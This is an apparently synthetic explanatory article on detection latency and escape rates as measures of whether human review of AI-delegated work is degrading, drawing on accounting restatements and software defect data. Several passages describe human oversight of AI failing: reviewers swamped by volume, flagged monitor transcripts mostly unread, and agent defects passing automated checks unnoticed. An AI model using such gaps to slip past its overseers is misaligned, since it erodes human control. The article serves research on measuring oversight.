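# Error detection latency and escape rates as signs that evaluation is slipping

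## What detection latency and escape rates measure

Detection latency and escape rate measure how well people find the errors in work they are responsible for. Detection latency is how long an error stays in the work before anyone notices it. Escape rate is the proportion of discovered errors that people find only after the work has gone into use. Computer engineers and software testers have long used versions of both. In 2026 researchers proposed similar measures for delegated work, meaning work that a person or organisation hands to an AI system, or to anyone else, but remains answerable for.

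An invented example helps define the terms. A consultancy has an AI system draft a market report for a customer. On 3 March the system writes that a market grew by 14 percent, but the source table shows 4 percent. A reviewer reads and approves the draft on 4 March, and the firm sends out the report on 6 March. On 3 August an analyst who works for the customer compares the figure with her own sales data and sees that it is wrong. She tells the firm on 10 August, and the firm issues a corrected report on 14 August.

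*Entry* is when an error becomes part of the work, here 3 March. *Discovery* is when someone recognises it as an error, here 3 August. If the analyst had found the figure odd in June and moved on, June would not count as discovery. *Detection latency* is the time from entry to discovery, here 153 days. Disclosure (10 August) and correction (14 August) have separate dates because an organisation can find a mistake quickly and still delay admitting it.

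The vocabulary comes from computing, with some changes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault (the cause), an error (the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure) and a failure (the moment the service delivered to users goes wrong). It calls an error latent if it is present but undetected, and detected if a message or signal indicates it. A wrong growth figure produces no such signal, so in office work a person has to recognise the error. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) defines error latency as the time from an error's occurrence to its detection or to the failure it causes. The second end point suits delegated work poorly, because a failure can occur while the error remains undiscovered. The customer might have lost money in May by ordering too much stock, without ever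 connecting the loss to the report.

The *handover point* is when work goes into use, such as when software is released or a report is published. Here it falls on 6 March, so the error spent 3 of its 153 days inside the firm and 150 outside. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar line between a system's development and its use. The handover point can be harder to place for an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes between an error in an output that the user goes on to use, an error that the agent carries into its own next steps, and an error that has already left the interaction. Two organisations that choose different handover points will get different escape rates from the same errors, so each has to choose its point in advance.

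An *escape* is an error that passes the handover point undiscovered. O'Reilly's *Avoiding the Dreaded "Test Escape"* therefore excludes bugs that testers found and managers chose to leave in. It also excludes bugs that testers could not reasonably have found, such as those that appear only with an unusual hardware set-up. This second exclusion is fair to the testers, but a measure meant to show whether people are losing the ability to find certain errors has to count those errors.

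The *escape rate* is then

escape rate = E / (B + E)

where B is the number of errors found before the handover point and E the number found after it, both within a stated period. (Software engineers often report the other side of the fraction, the share removed before release.) The period matters because escapes take time to surface. DevelopSense, a site on software testing, reprints a client's definition of the measure with the reminder that the number of escapes is always zero until the product is out. The site's author adds that he does not advocate using it. A report sent out last week will have an excellent escape rate too.

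The *outsider share* is the share of discovered errors first found by someone outside the organisation that made or checked the work. Insiders also find some escapes. If the consultancy's own editor had caught the mistaken 14 percent figure in May while preparing the next edition, the error would still have been an escape but would not have counted towards the outsider share. Records of who found an error also help establish when it was found. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) used the details of each issue record, the text of the report and the reporter's identity to infer whether a bug had escaped testing.

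Latency depends on the *detection rate*, the chance per unit of time that someone finds an error that is still unfound. Statisticians call this a hazard. If people keep finding 10 percent of the remaining errors each month, 59 percent of the original errors remain after five months, and the average wait is ten months. At 5 percent, 77 percent remain after five months, and the average wait is twenty months. In practice the rate varies a lot. For the wrong growth figure, it was high on 4 March, when a reviewer had the page open, close to zero while the report lay in the customer's files, and high again once an analyst needed the number.

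### Why one number is not enough

Latency matters because harm builds up while nobody knows about the error. By August the customer may have planned a year's purchases around 14 percent growth, and the consultancy may have copied the figure into later reports.

A large computation saves a copy of its state at intervals so that it can return to the last good copy when something goes wrong. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes an error that occurs just before a save and is detected just after it. The newest copy is then corrupt too, and the system has to go back to the one before. Two copies are enough as long as detection takes no longer than the interval between saves, but they may not be if it takes longer. Similarly, a firm that issues monthly reports, reuses its own figures and finds errors after five months has about five editions to recheck.

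The escape rate shows whether errors were caught before or after the handover point, which latency does not show. If a draft waits four months for a reviewer who then spots the mistake immediately, the latency is long but the error has not escaped. An error found by a customer who checks every figure on the day the report arrives has escaped, even though its latency is only a few days.

Suppose one firm's reviewers catch nineteen errors in twenty, and the twentieth surfaces after three years. Another firm's reviewers catch half, and customers find the rest within a week. The second firm has a much higher escape rate, and it relies on customers to find errors for free, which they may stop doing. But the first firm's rare escapes could easily cost more. A manager who saw only the escape rate or only the detection latency would misjudge at least one of these firms.

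### Why researchers propose them for AI work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal. It concerns AI companies that use AI systems to do their own research and development, and one of its fourteen metrics is "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would take a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each output, it would record what human review the output received, how far AI systems helped with that review, what defects the output had, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, after review but before production, or after production. The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, broken down by severity. The time until discovery is a detection latency, and the records would also contain the data needed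 to calculate an escape rate. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as taking the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

Volume is part of the case for the effort. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares G, the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G stays at or below H, review is genuine. As G rises above H, less attention is available for each decision, and when G is far above H, approval becomes a formality based on proxy signals. Suppose a careful reading of a market report takes an hour and the reviewer has six hours a day. She can read six reports carefully, but sixty would leave her six minutes each, and she would probably look only at the layout and the summary.

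Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on the same asymmetry. They argue that a person who can judge one agent's output well runs out of time when a hundred agents work at once. The model assumes that unaided human time does not scale with what agents produce, so it can show what follows from the asymmetry but is not evidence for it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report from the AI company Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, but this ratio does not show how many errors got through.

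Some output is also hard to judge even with time to spare. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that made them fail. Participants readily identified faulty output when something visibly failed, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident while missing them. Some ran only generic checks, while others had evidence of the defect and misread it. This laboratory study covered only a first review, so it cannot show how long such defects would have lasted in real use, but it suggests that the errors that last would be those that cause no visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that reviewing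 outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors.

Volume may well be the more pressing of the two problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect it to threaten human oversight long before AI systems produce anything that experts could not understand. Chan and colleagues, however, list ways in which automation could improve checking. It could give researchers more time and better tools for review. AI systems also leave far more detailed logs than human workers do, and more capable systems might make fewer errors. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether checking is getting worse.

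### The claim, and the difficulty with it

The claim to test is that increasing detection latency is a sign of *slipping evaluation*, which means that people become worse over time at finding errors in the work they delegate. In the worst case, people would slowly lose control as they kept approving work they could no longer judge.

Chan and colleagues would record the time until discovery, but they name only a rising frequency of defects as a warning sign. The claim about latency depends on a further step. If people get worse at finding errors, the detection rate falls and errors stay in the work for longer. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, but a longer latency does not necessarily mean that checking has got worse, because latency can lengthen for other reasons.

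In their model, Catalini and colleagues use "feedback latency" for the time it takes to learn the true outcome of a task, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture investment. Feedback latency is a property of the task, whereas detection latency also depends on whether anyone checks. The cost of verifying a task in the model is the expert's wage multiplied by the feedback latency and divided by the expert's experience, since an experienced person can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. A firm that moves its AI systems from writing code to writing five-year forecasts should therefore expect a longer detection latency, even if its reviewers are as good as before.

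Bodkin and colleagues object for different reasons. They consider defect rates and times to discovery lagging indicators, with no threshold at which a company should stop. They would rather test directly whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The lag is worst where the measure matters most, because an organisation that takes two years to find its errors will also take about two years to learn how slow it is.

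The basic difficulty is that both numbers are computed only from errors that somebody found. Suppose that 100 errors enter a firm's reports in one year. Reviewers find 60 before handover, and 40 escape. Over the next twelve months, people find 20 of the 40: 5 obvious ones after one month and 15 subtle ones after ten. The measured escape rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent, although 40 percent escaped. If handover comes soon after the errors enter, and latency is counted from handover, the average latency of the 20 escapes found is a little under eight months.

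The next year, everything is the same except that customers have stopped checking the reports carefully. They find the 5 obvious errors after a month and none of the subtle ones. The measured escape rate drops to 5 out of 65, about 8 percent, and the average latency drops to one month. Both numbers have improved, but customers are now relying on reports that contain 35 unfound errors, up from 20 a year earlier.

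Recent work always seems to have short detection latencies, because errors that take longer to find are not yet in the count. An error introduced in July appears in a count made at the end of August only if someone found it within two months. A real increase in latency therefore stays hidden until the slower discoveries come in. Careful analysis of the errors already found cannot fully correct for this, because it leaves out the errors nobody has noticed. To learn about those, an organisation has to look for them without waiting for a complaint, either by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers miss or by re-examining a sample of finished work more thoroughly.

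## Dating an error: the start and end points used for accounting misstatements

The consultancy in the example knew the exact day the wrong growth figure went into its report. Few organisations can date their errors this precisely, though public companies are a partial exception. Companies listed in the United States file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and when they correct a past error, the filings show which periods were wrong. Researchers have used these filings to measure delays across thousands of errors, but they chose different start and end points, and their results differ by years.

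A restatement corrects an error in accounts that a company has already issued. *2021 Financial Restatements* (2022), an annual review by the data firm Audit Analytics, describes three ways to correct such an error. If the error would change a reasonable investor's view of the results, the company announces it and then reissues the old accounts with correct figures, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. For a smaller error, the company can either revise the earlier figures in its next regular report (a "little r" restatement) or put the whole correction into the current period and leave the old figures alone. This last method does not count as a restatement, so errors corrected that way are missing from the data.

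Five dates then describe a misstatement:

1. the start of the first misstated period, usually a quarter or a year;
2. the end of the last misstated period;
3. internal discovery, when the company concludes that its accounts are wrong;
4. the public announcement;
5. the filing of corrected accounts.

Only Big R restatements have a separate fourth date, because companies give no advance notice of little r restatements. Since August 2004, a company that concludes investors should no longer rely on its old accounts has had four business days to announce this under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K.

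### One misstatement, three answers

A hypothetical software company sells two-year support contracts. On 1 March 2021, its accounts department starts counting the full price of each contract as revenue on the day of sale, although the rules require the company to spread it over two years. The department repeats the mistake for every new contract, so the accounts are wrong from the first quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. On 5 February 2024, an accountant preparing the annual report recognises the error. The company announces it on 8 February and files corrected accounts on 9 May.

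Audit Analytics measures the length of the misstated period, which is 1,003 days in this case. *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility* (Hirschey, Smith and Wilson, 2015) measures from the end of the misstated period to the announcement, which is 131 days. *Bringing Darkness to Light* (Schmidt and Wilkins, 2013) measures the "dark period" from internal discovery to the release of the corrected figures, which is 94 days. The detection latency, from the error's entry on 1 March 2021 to its discovery, is 1,071 days.

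The length of the misstated period is not always the best of the three measures. If the company had made the mistake only in the first quarter of 2021, only that quarter's accounts had needed correcting, and every later date had stayed the same, the misstated period would have been one quarter long, however long the error went undetected.

| Measure | Mistake repeated for eleven quarters | Mistake in one quarter only |
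|---|---|---|
| Length of the misstated period | 1,003 days | 90 days |
| End of the misstated period to announcement | 131 days | 1,044 days |
| Dark period (discovery to corrected figures) | 94 days | 94 days |
| Detection latency (entry to discovery) | 1,071 days | 1,071 days |

When a mistake repeats, the misstated period grows until somebody notices, so its length comes close to the latency. The gap that Hirschey and colleagues measure stays short however long the mistake lasted, because the misstated period runs up to the last accounts issued before discovery, and a listed company issues new ones every three months. With a single mistake, the misstated period stays short and the gap comes close to the latency. Any real sample contains both kinds of mistake, so an average on either measure depends on the mix. The sum of the two measures is safer. It comes to 1,134 days in both columns,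 about two months more than the true latency, mainly because the misstated period starts on the first day of the quarter, two months before the mistake.

Latency also depends on how many errors the company is considered to have made. If each of the eleven wrong quarters counts as a separate error that entered on the last day of the quarter, the average latency is about 585 days. Counting all eleven as one error is also defensible, but switching between the two methods would change an organisation's measured latency by more than a year, even if its checking stayed the same.

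### The dark period in practice

Schmidt and Wilkins studied companies that announced, between 2004 and 2009, that their accounts were wrong without yet giving usable figures. They kept 154 of 512 candidates. On average, the misstated period lasted 3.26 years and discovery came 0.44 years after it ended, or about 3.7 years after the first wrong figures. The dark period, between the announcement and the usable figures, then lasted 92 days on average, with a median of 52.5. Treating the dark period as the detection latency would therefore give an average of about three months instead of 3.7 years.

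For the middle half of these companies, about four to six months passed between the end of the misstated period and discovery. The reporting calendar would produce roughly this narrow range if most of the mistakes were still going on when someone found them.

The 92 days are not typical of restatements in general, because Schmidt and Wilkins selected companies that could not give the figures at once. They also counted seven companies that never published the details as having taken 365 days, which probably makes the average too low. The dark period averaged 144 days in cases that involved fraud or a regulatory investigation, against 75 days in the rest. After adjusting for such differences, they found that the dark period was about 38 percent shorter where an accounting expert chaired the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. These results are about how fast a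 company can work out the size of a known mistake, which matters to investors but is a different skill from noticing the mistake.

The discovery date needs some caution because it comes from the company's own notice and marks when management concluded that the accounts were unreliable. An accountant may have known for weeks by then. The companies announced the problem 3.45 days after the stated discovery on average, and 94 percent did so within six days. These short delays may overstate how promptly the companies reported, because the four-day deadline runs from management's conclusion and management has some control over the timing of that conclusion.

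### Trends in the misstated period

Most published trend data use the length of the misstated period. Scholz, in *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, studied 10,479 restatements from 2003 to 2012. The average period fell from over two years in 2005 to under eighteen months by 2012. The Center for Audit Quality, the non-profit group that commissioned that study, later published another under the same title, covering 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022 (1,352 Big R and 4,441 little r). The law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the later study gives an average period of 1.44 years for all restatements and 1.60 years for Big R ones. The average declined over the decade to a low of 1.05 years, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024).

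The Center takes this decline as a sign that company controls are catching errors. Teitelbaum (2024), a member of its staff, infers in *Restatement Trends* that companies are identifying errors more quickly. This may be right, but the length of the misstated period alone cannot establish it. The share of restatements that affected only interim results, which auditors had not yet checked, was 46 percent in 2022, the highest in the ten years. Perhaps companies were catching mistakes before the annual audit when they would once have repeated them for years. But a shift from repeated mistakes to single ones would also shorten the average period, as the table above shows, even if people took as long as before to find them. To tell these two explanations apart, an analyst would also need to know the time between the end of the misstated period and the error's discovery.

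The decline was also interrupted in 2023, when the average period rose to 438 days, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* for 2024, which uses the Audit Analytics database. The Center's low of 1.05 years is about 383 days, though the two organisations may not include the same restatements. For 2025, Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements, down from 477 in 2024 and the second-lowest number in twenty years. A falling count could mean fewer errors or fewer discoveries. Economists have used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden.

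### Did checking improve after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on American company accounts after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. If detection latency reflects the quality of checking, it should have fallen afterwards. In the working paper *The Effect of Restatement Detection Speed on Reporting Credibility*, Hirschey, Smith and Wilson (2013) found that companies detected accounting irregularities more quickly after the Act. In a 2015 article, they also found that restatement disclosures were more timely after the reforms, and that shorter detection periods were associated with better corporate governance and with changes of executives or auditors, but not with the characteristics of the restatements. This suggests that the people doing the checking mattered more than the type of error.

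The evidence has two weaknesses. It compares the years before the reforms with the years after, and much else changed between them. The measure also ends at the public announcement, and the four-day rule took effect in 2004. A company that used to withhold a known error for two months and now announces it within days will appear to detect errors two months faster, so some of the improvement may be faster disclosure.

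Better checking can raise average latency at first, because some of the errors found will have been there for years. Larger companies first reported on internal controls under the Act for financial years that ended after mid-November 2004. In Scholz's figures, the average misstated period was over two years in 2005, and the number of restatements peaked at 1,784 in 2006. Scholz did not test whether the new checks brought old errors to light, but that would fit the timing.

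### How one regulatory statement distorted the series

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a shell company that raises money from investors to buy a private business. SPACs usually issue warrants, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. Most SPACs recorded their warrants as equity, at the original cost. On 12 April 2021 two senior SEC officials published a statement, reproduced in Columbia Law School's *SEC Speaks on Accounting and Reporting Considerations for SPAC Warrants*, which concluded that companies should treat warrants with certain common terms as liabilities and update their value in the accounts every period. The statement had no legal force, but companies disclosed more than 600 warrant restatements after it. A second wave followed in November, when more than 500 companies reclassified shares that investors could redeem for cash. The SEC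 had also objected to how companies originally classified these shares.

Audit Analytics counted 1,470 restatements in 2021, up 289 percent from 2020, and attributed 77 percent of them to these two issues. Excluding those, the number of restatements fell by 10 percent from 2020. Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, reports that the average misstated period was about 300 days for all restatements that year and about 500 days without the SPACs. The average time from announcement to corrected accounts was about 10 days with the SPACs and about 30 without.

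These rounded figures imply that the SPAC restatements covered about 240 days on average. Many of the companies were new, which limited how long their accounts could have been misstated. Corrected accounts probably came quickly because hundreds of companies were making the same correction, which the SEC had just described to them. Since the SEC had found the problem for all of them, the overall averages for 2021 are not evidence that companies had become much faster at finding and fixing errors.

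It is also unclear when these errors began. The law firm Davis Polk noted in *SEC statement on accounting treatment of SPAC warrants* (2021) that the SEC's view went against widespread practice. The restatements date the errors from the day the warrants first appeared in the accounts, but few accountants would have called those accounts wrong before April 2021. A company would create the same difficulty if it tightened its standards for AI-written code and then logged every older file that fell short as an error dating from the day the system wrote it.

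The Center for Audit Quality left 1,155 SPAC restatements out of its study, and *Data Points* (2025), by staff at the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, also excludes the warrant restatements. This makes sense for following the general trend, but the excluded cases show how hundreds of companies and their auditors can share one mistaken reading of a rule until someone outside questions it. An AI system that many teams use could spread a mistake in the same way, so it is better to publish the figures both with and without such a cluster. Smaller clusters matter too. Restatements rose from 434 in 2023 to 479 in 2024, and *Restatements* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that former clients of a single audit firm, BF Borgers, accounted for most of the increase.

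### What a log of errors in AI work should record

An organisation that keeps its own log can avoid most of these problems by recording every date separately and choosing the measure afterwards. The table shows the fields, filled in for the consultancy's market report.

| Field | Entry for the market report | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Error and repeats | 14 percent written for 4 percent; no later reports affected | Stops one repeated mistake from counting as many |
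| Entry | 3 March | Starts the detection latency |
| Review | 4 March; one reviewer, who approved the draft | Shows what checking the error survived |
| Handover | 6 March | Separates escapes from errors caught in time |
| Last affected output | 6 March | Shows whether the mistake was still going on at discovery |
| Discovery | 3 August | Ends the detection latency |
| Finder | Analyst at the customer | Gives the outsider share |
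| How found | Comparison with the customer's own sales data | Separates routine checks from chance and from special searches |
| Disclosure | 10 August | Keeps slow reporting apart from slow detection |
| Correction | 14 August | Shows how long the repair took |
| Severity | High; set by an editor who had no part in the report | Keeps trivial errors from hiding serious ones |
| Standard broken | Figures must match the source table; in force since January | Identifies errors that exist only because a rule changed |
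| Common cause | None known | Links errors that one event or one faulty system produced |

The person who recognised the error should supply the discovery date, since a manager who confirms it afterwards may have reasons to prefer a later one. If nobody can establish the entry date, the log should give the earliest and latest possible dates. A document's version history often narrows the range. If an error is still uncorrected, the log should note when someone last checked and leave the correction field blank, because a made-up figure such as 365 days would distort the average.

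The organisation needs to set a written severity scale in advance. In accounting, the company and its auditors judge whether an error is material, and that judgment determines whether the company has to announce it publicly. The people who produced a piece of AI work would have a similar interest in calling its errors minor. The log should include minor errors too, so that someone else can review the grading later. It also needs fields to record whether an error came from the AI system or a person, since the two often work on the same text.

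Many organisations already keep a complaints register, which typically records when each complaint arrived and when someone resolved it. Such a register would show the wrong growth figure as a problem that lasted four days, from 10 to 14 August, whereas the full log gives a detection latency of 153 days.

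## Counting escapes: defect removal efficiency in software

Once a log shows whether people found each error before or after handover, the escape rate is a simple division. Software companies have made this calculation since at least the 1970s, with a program's release as the handover point. They usually report the complement, *defect removal efficiency* (DRE), which is the number of errors removed before release divided by that number plus the errors found within a fixed period afterwards:

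DRE = B / (B + E) = 1 − escape rate

Defect removal efficiency is the percentage of known software errors, called defects or bugs, that developers find before release. Capers Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, counts bugs that customers report in the first 90 days after release. If developers find 90 bugs before release and customers report 10 in that period, the efficiency is 90 percent. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects data on software projects, stops counting at 30 days, and Jones notes that its scores are higher than his for that reason.

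The measure grew out of work at IBM in the 1970s, when Jones worked there. Programs were getting larger, quality had become a serious problem, and the company began to count errors in requirements, designs, code, manuals and repairs. Jones (1996), in an earlier article also called *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, dates the measure's use at top companies to the 1960s.

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) gave an early formula for defect removal efficiency. Fagan worked at IBM on inspections, in which about four people go through a design or a piece of code to find errors. His "error detection efficiency" is the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the number in the product before the inspection. Nobody knows that total, so Fagan used the errors found by the end of the study. In a program written at the insurer Aetna, inspections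 found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing, which checks each part of a program separately, found 8 more. No more turned up in acceptance testing or six months of use. The efficiency was therefore 38 out of 46, or 82 percent, assuming that six months of use would have exposed any remaining errors.

### Tracing errors from stage to stage

If the log also records the stage at which each error entered, an organisation can calculate the efficiency of every stage. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, shows this in a table with invented numbers. The columns show where errors entered, and the rows show where people found them. A final column gives each stage's efficiency, which is the number of errors found at that stage divided by the number present.

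| Found in | Requirements | Design | Coding | Unit test | Integration test | System test | After release | Total found | Stage efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5 | | | | | | | 5 | 5/15 = 33% |
| Design | 2 | 14 | | | | | | 16 | 16/48 = 33% |
| Coding | 3 | 9 | 49 | | | | | 61 | 61/130 = 47% |
| Unit test | 0 | 2 | 22 | 8 | | | | 32 | 32/77 = 42% |
| Integration test | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | | | 13 | 13/50 = 26% |
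| System test | 1 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | 21 | 21/38 = 55% |
| After release | 4 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | |
| Total entered | 15 | 38 | 98 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 166 | |

By the end of the design stage, 15 requirements errors and 38 design errors had entered, 53 in all. The team had found 5 of them before design began, and it found 16 of the remaining 48 during design. Over the whole project, the team found 148 errors before release and 17 escaped, so the overall efficiency is 148 out of 165, or 90 percent. The eighteenth error found after release is not counted because it also entered after release, perhaps in a repair, so no earlier check could have caught it.

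The columns show that only 6 of the 98 coding errors escaped, compared with 4 of the 15 requirements errors. A related measure, phase containment, is the share of a stage's own errors that people find before the stage ends. For design it is 14 out of 38, or 37 percent, below the 70 percent that RIT considers very good.

These percentages change as more errors are found. On the day of release, before customers had reported any errors, only 11 requirements errors were known, so the requirements stage scored 5 out of 11, or 45 percent, instead of 33 percent. System test scored 21 out of 21. The last check in any sequence scores 100 percent until somebody finds an error after it, so an organisation that doesn't check for errors after its final review will always give that review a perfect score, even if it misses errors.

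*Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (Nichols, McHale and colleagues, 2018) includes a real table of this kind, covering about 18,000 errors from five avionics projects that essentially the same team carried out one after another. Of the 5,389 errors that entered during detailed design, the team found 80 percent before coding began and 10 percent only in unit test. A design error took 5.3 minutes to fix on average when found in design inspection and 37.2 minutes when found in unit test. Although the team followed a strict process, its records list 233 coding errors as found in design inspection, which normally comes before coding. The table stops at system test, so it gives no escape rate for the finished software.

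### How later reporting changes the score

Suppose a team finds 170 errors before release and customers report 30 in the first 90 days. The defect removal efficiency is 170 out of 200, or 85 percent. If customers report another 20 over the following year, it falls to 170 out of 220, or 77 percent, even though the software and the team's work on it are the same in both calculations.

Suppose that customers had reported only 10 of the first 30 errors. The 90-day score would have been 170 out of 180, or 94 percent. Customers might have used the program less, found the reporting form tiresome or failed to notice that its output was wrong, and in each case the team would appear to have improved. The score can even rise while the team gets worse. If its reviewers had missed 50 of the errors they used to catch, and customers had still reported only 10, the score would have been 120 out of 130, or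 92 percent, compared with the original 85 percent.

The right length for the counting period depends on how quickly people start to use the software. Kan writes in *Software Quality Metrics Overview* that, in his experience at IBM, people usually found more than 95 percent of an operating system's defects within four years of release, and most defects in application software within two. A 90-day count would miss many of these. In the comments to DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, software tester Michael Bolton describes a worse mismatch at one of his clients. The client counted escapes for six months after release, but its customers were large companies that typically took about a year to begin a pilot and up to two years to install the software everywhere. Most bug reports arrived after the count closed, when the developers had moved on to other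 projects. The testers knew this and were cynical about the measure.

A carelessly defined escape rate can fall when customers find more bugs. In a client's procedure that DevelopSense reprints as an exercise in finding faults, escapes count for only one year after release, but the total number of bugs has no end date. A bug found after eighteen months therefore adds only to the total. With 170 bugs found before release, 30 in the first year and 20 later, the later bugs would lower the escape rate from 15 percent to just under 14. Each business unit at this company had a target for its escape rate.

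Targets also give people a reason not to report errors. Fagan insisted that managers never use inspection results to appraise programmers, and he knew of no case in three years where a manager had used the results against anyone. The same rule makes sense for escapes, because the team being scored often runs the system that receives the complaints.

An organisation can make the score more informative by giving every release the same counting period and updating the score at fixed later dates, such as one year and two years. It should also track how much people use the product. Kan's problems per user-month divides all the problems customers report by the number of licences in use multiplied by the months covered. If usage is steady and reports per user fall sharply, the product may have improved or customers may have stopped reporting. The count can't show which, but it gives a manager a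 reason to find out. Kan notes that this measure can also mislead, because rapid sales growth makes it look extraordinarily good.

### Jones's averages and their critics

The most widely repeated figures on removal efficiency come from Jones, who gives approximate averages for more than 13,000 American projects as of 2011. He expresses them per function point, a measure of how much a program does, based on its inputs, outputs, files and similar features.

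| Where the bug entered | Bugs per function point | Delivered to customers | Removed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Documents | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Faulty repairs | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Total | 5.00 | 0.75 | 85% |

On these figures, coding accounts for over a third of all bugs but only an eighth of those that reach customers, while requirements account for a fifth of all bugs and nearly a third of those that reach customers. That is plausible, because a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing if the tests are based on the same mistaken requirements. Jones also reports that most kinds of testing find fewer than half of the bugs present, whereas formal code inspections find 85 percent on average. He concludes that testing alone cannot raise a project's defect removal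 efficiency above 95 percent.

It is unclear how far these figures can be trusted. Bolton bought three of Jones's books to find out where the numbers of bugs per function point came from, but found no explanation in them. In the 1997 book, a program's "defect potential" was the sum of all defects people found in it, but by 2008 it was the probable number of defects. Jones conceded in 1997 that the data were "clearly biased", since very few companies tracked defects precisely enough. Bolton also found slides from seven years between 2000 and 2013 with identical tables of averages, although several of the presentations were described as surveys of the state of the art in the year they were given. *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* repeats the 2011 numbers of bugs per function point for 2012 and ranks twenty countries by removal efficiency, based on what Jones calls a comparatively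 small number of studies.

One worked example in the 2011 article also contains arithmetic errors. It follows 5,000 bugs through four rounds of testing, and 7 percent of repairs introduce a new bug. In the first round, testers find 1,900 bugs and the repairs add 133, so 3,233 should remain. Jones has 2,967 because he subtracted the 133 instead of adding them. With the new bugs added in every round, about 835 would reach customers, rather than his 613. His final percentage is still close to the correct one because a second error offsets the first. He got 85.32 percent by dividing delivered bugs by removed bugs and subtracting the result from one. His own definition gives 87 percent with his counts and 84 percent with the corrected ones.

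The avionics data of Nichols and colleagues agree only partly with Jones's figures where the two can be compared. Code inspections removed 68 percent of the errors present, within his range of 60 to 96 percent but well below his average. Unit tests removed 51 percent, slightly more than his maximum. About 10 percent of coding errors lasted until unit test, the same share as for design errors, so the gap Jones reports between the two was not visible at that point. The data cover five projects by one team, too few to refute an average, and unit test comes well before release. Still, 85 percent is better read as one consultant's rough estimate for an earlier period than as a benchmark for a company today. Kan recommends that companies compare their defect rates with their own history, because definitions differ so much between products.

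### What to count

A company that follows this advice still has to keep its definitions stable, and some of them affect the score as much as the counting period does.

The starting point of the count matters because people and AI systems correct many mistakes before anyone else sees them. Bolton asks whether a mistyped name is a defect if the programmer deletes it three seconds later. An AI coding agent leaves a log of such corrections, so a company could count them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by AI and found that 15 of 105 instances of code generation contained errors that were fixed before the code was committed, that is, saved to the project's permanent record. Eight were faults in new tests, four were faults in the program's own logic, and three were failures to update existing tests. Standard defect counts begin at the commit, so they include none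 of these errors. If a company added 100 self-corrected errors to the 170 in the earlier example, its efficiency would rise from 85 to 90 percent, but customers would receive the same software.

Severity can matter more than the overall percentage. If 10 of the 170 errors found before release were severe, and so were 10 of the 30 found afterwards, the overall efficiency would be 85 percent but the efficiency for severe errors would be only 50 percent. Separate figures for each severity level are clearer than a single weighted score. Giving each severe error ten times the weight of a minor one would produce 68 percent, but there is no obvious reason to choose ten rather than five or fifty. RIT advises leaving out minor and cosmetic defects altogether, because reviewers can raise the score by being fussier about trivial things. It also recommends showing raw counts, such as 32 out of 77, because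 a percentage alone doesn't show how small the numbers are.

A bug reported by fifty customers counts as one escape. Kan separates valid and unique defects, which describe the product, from customer problems, which include repeat reports, unclear manuals and user errors. Repeat reports are still worth logging. A bug that fifty customers reported was hard to miss, and a release with many bugs reported only once probably has others that nobody has reported yet.

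Excusing escapes that testers could not reasonably have found also raises the score. If managers excused 12 of the 30 escapes, the efficiency would rise from 85 to 90 percent. The company can instead count these escapes, record the judgment in the log, and watch whether such cases become more common.

### Before and after AI coding tools

The studies of AI coding tools from 2026 mostly report the number or severity of defects rather than the share removed before release. In *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed the development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an AI coding assistant. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Adoption brought no statistically significant fall in defects per unit of code, but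 the defects became more severe. A removal efficiency that counts all defects equally could easily have missed this increase in severity.

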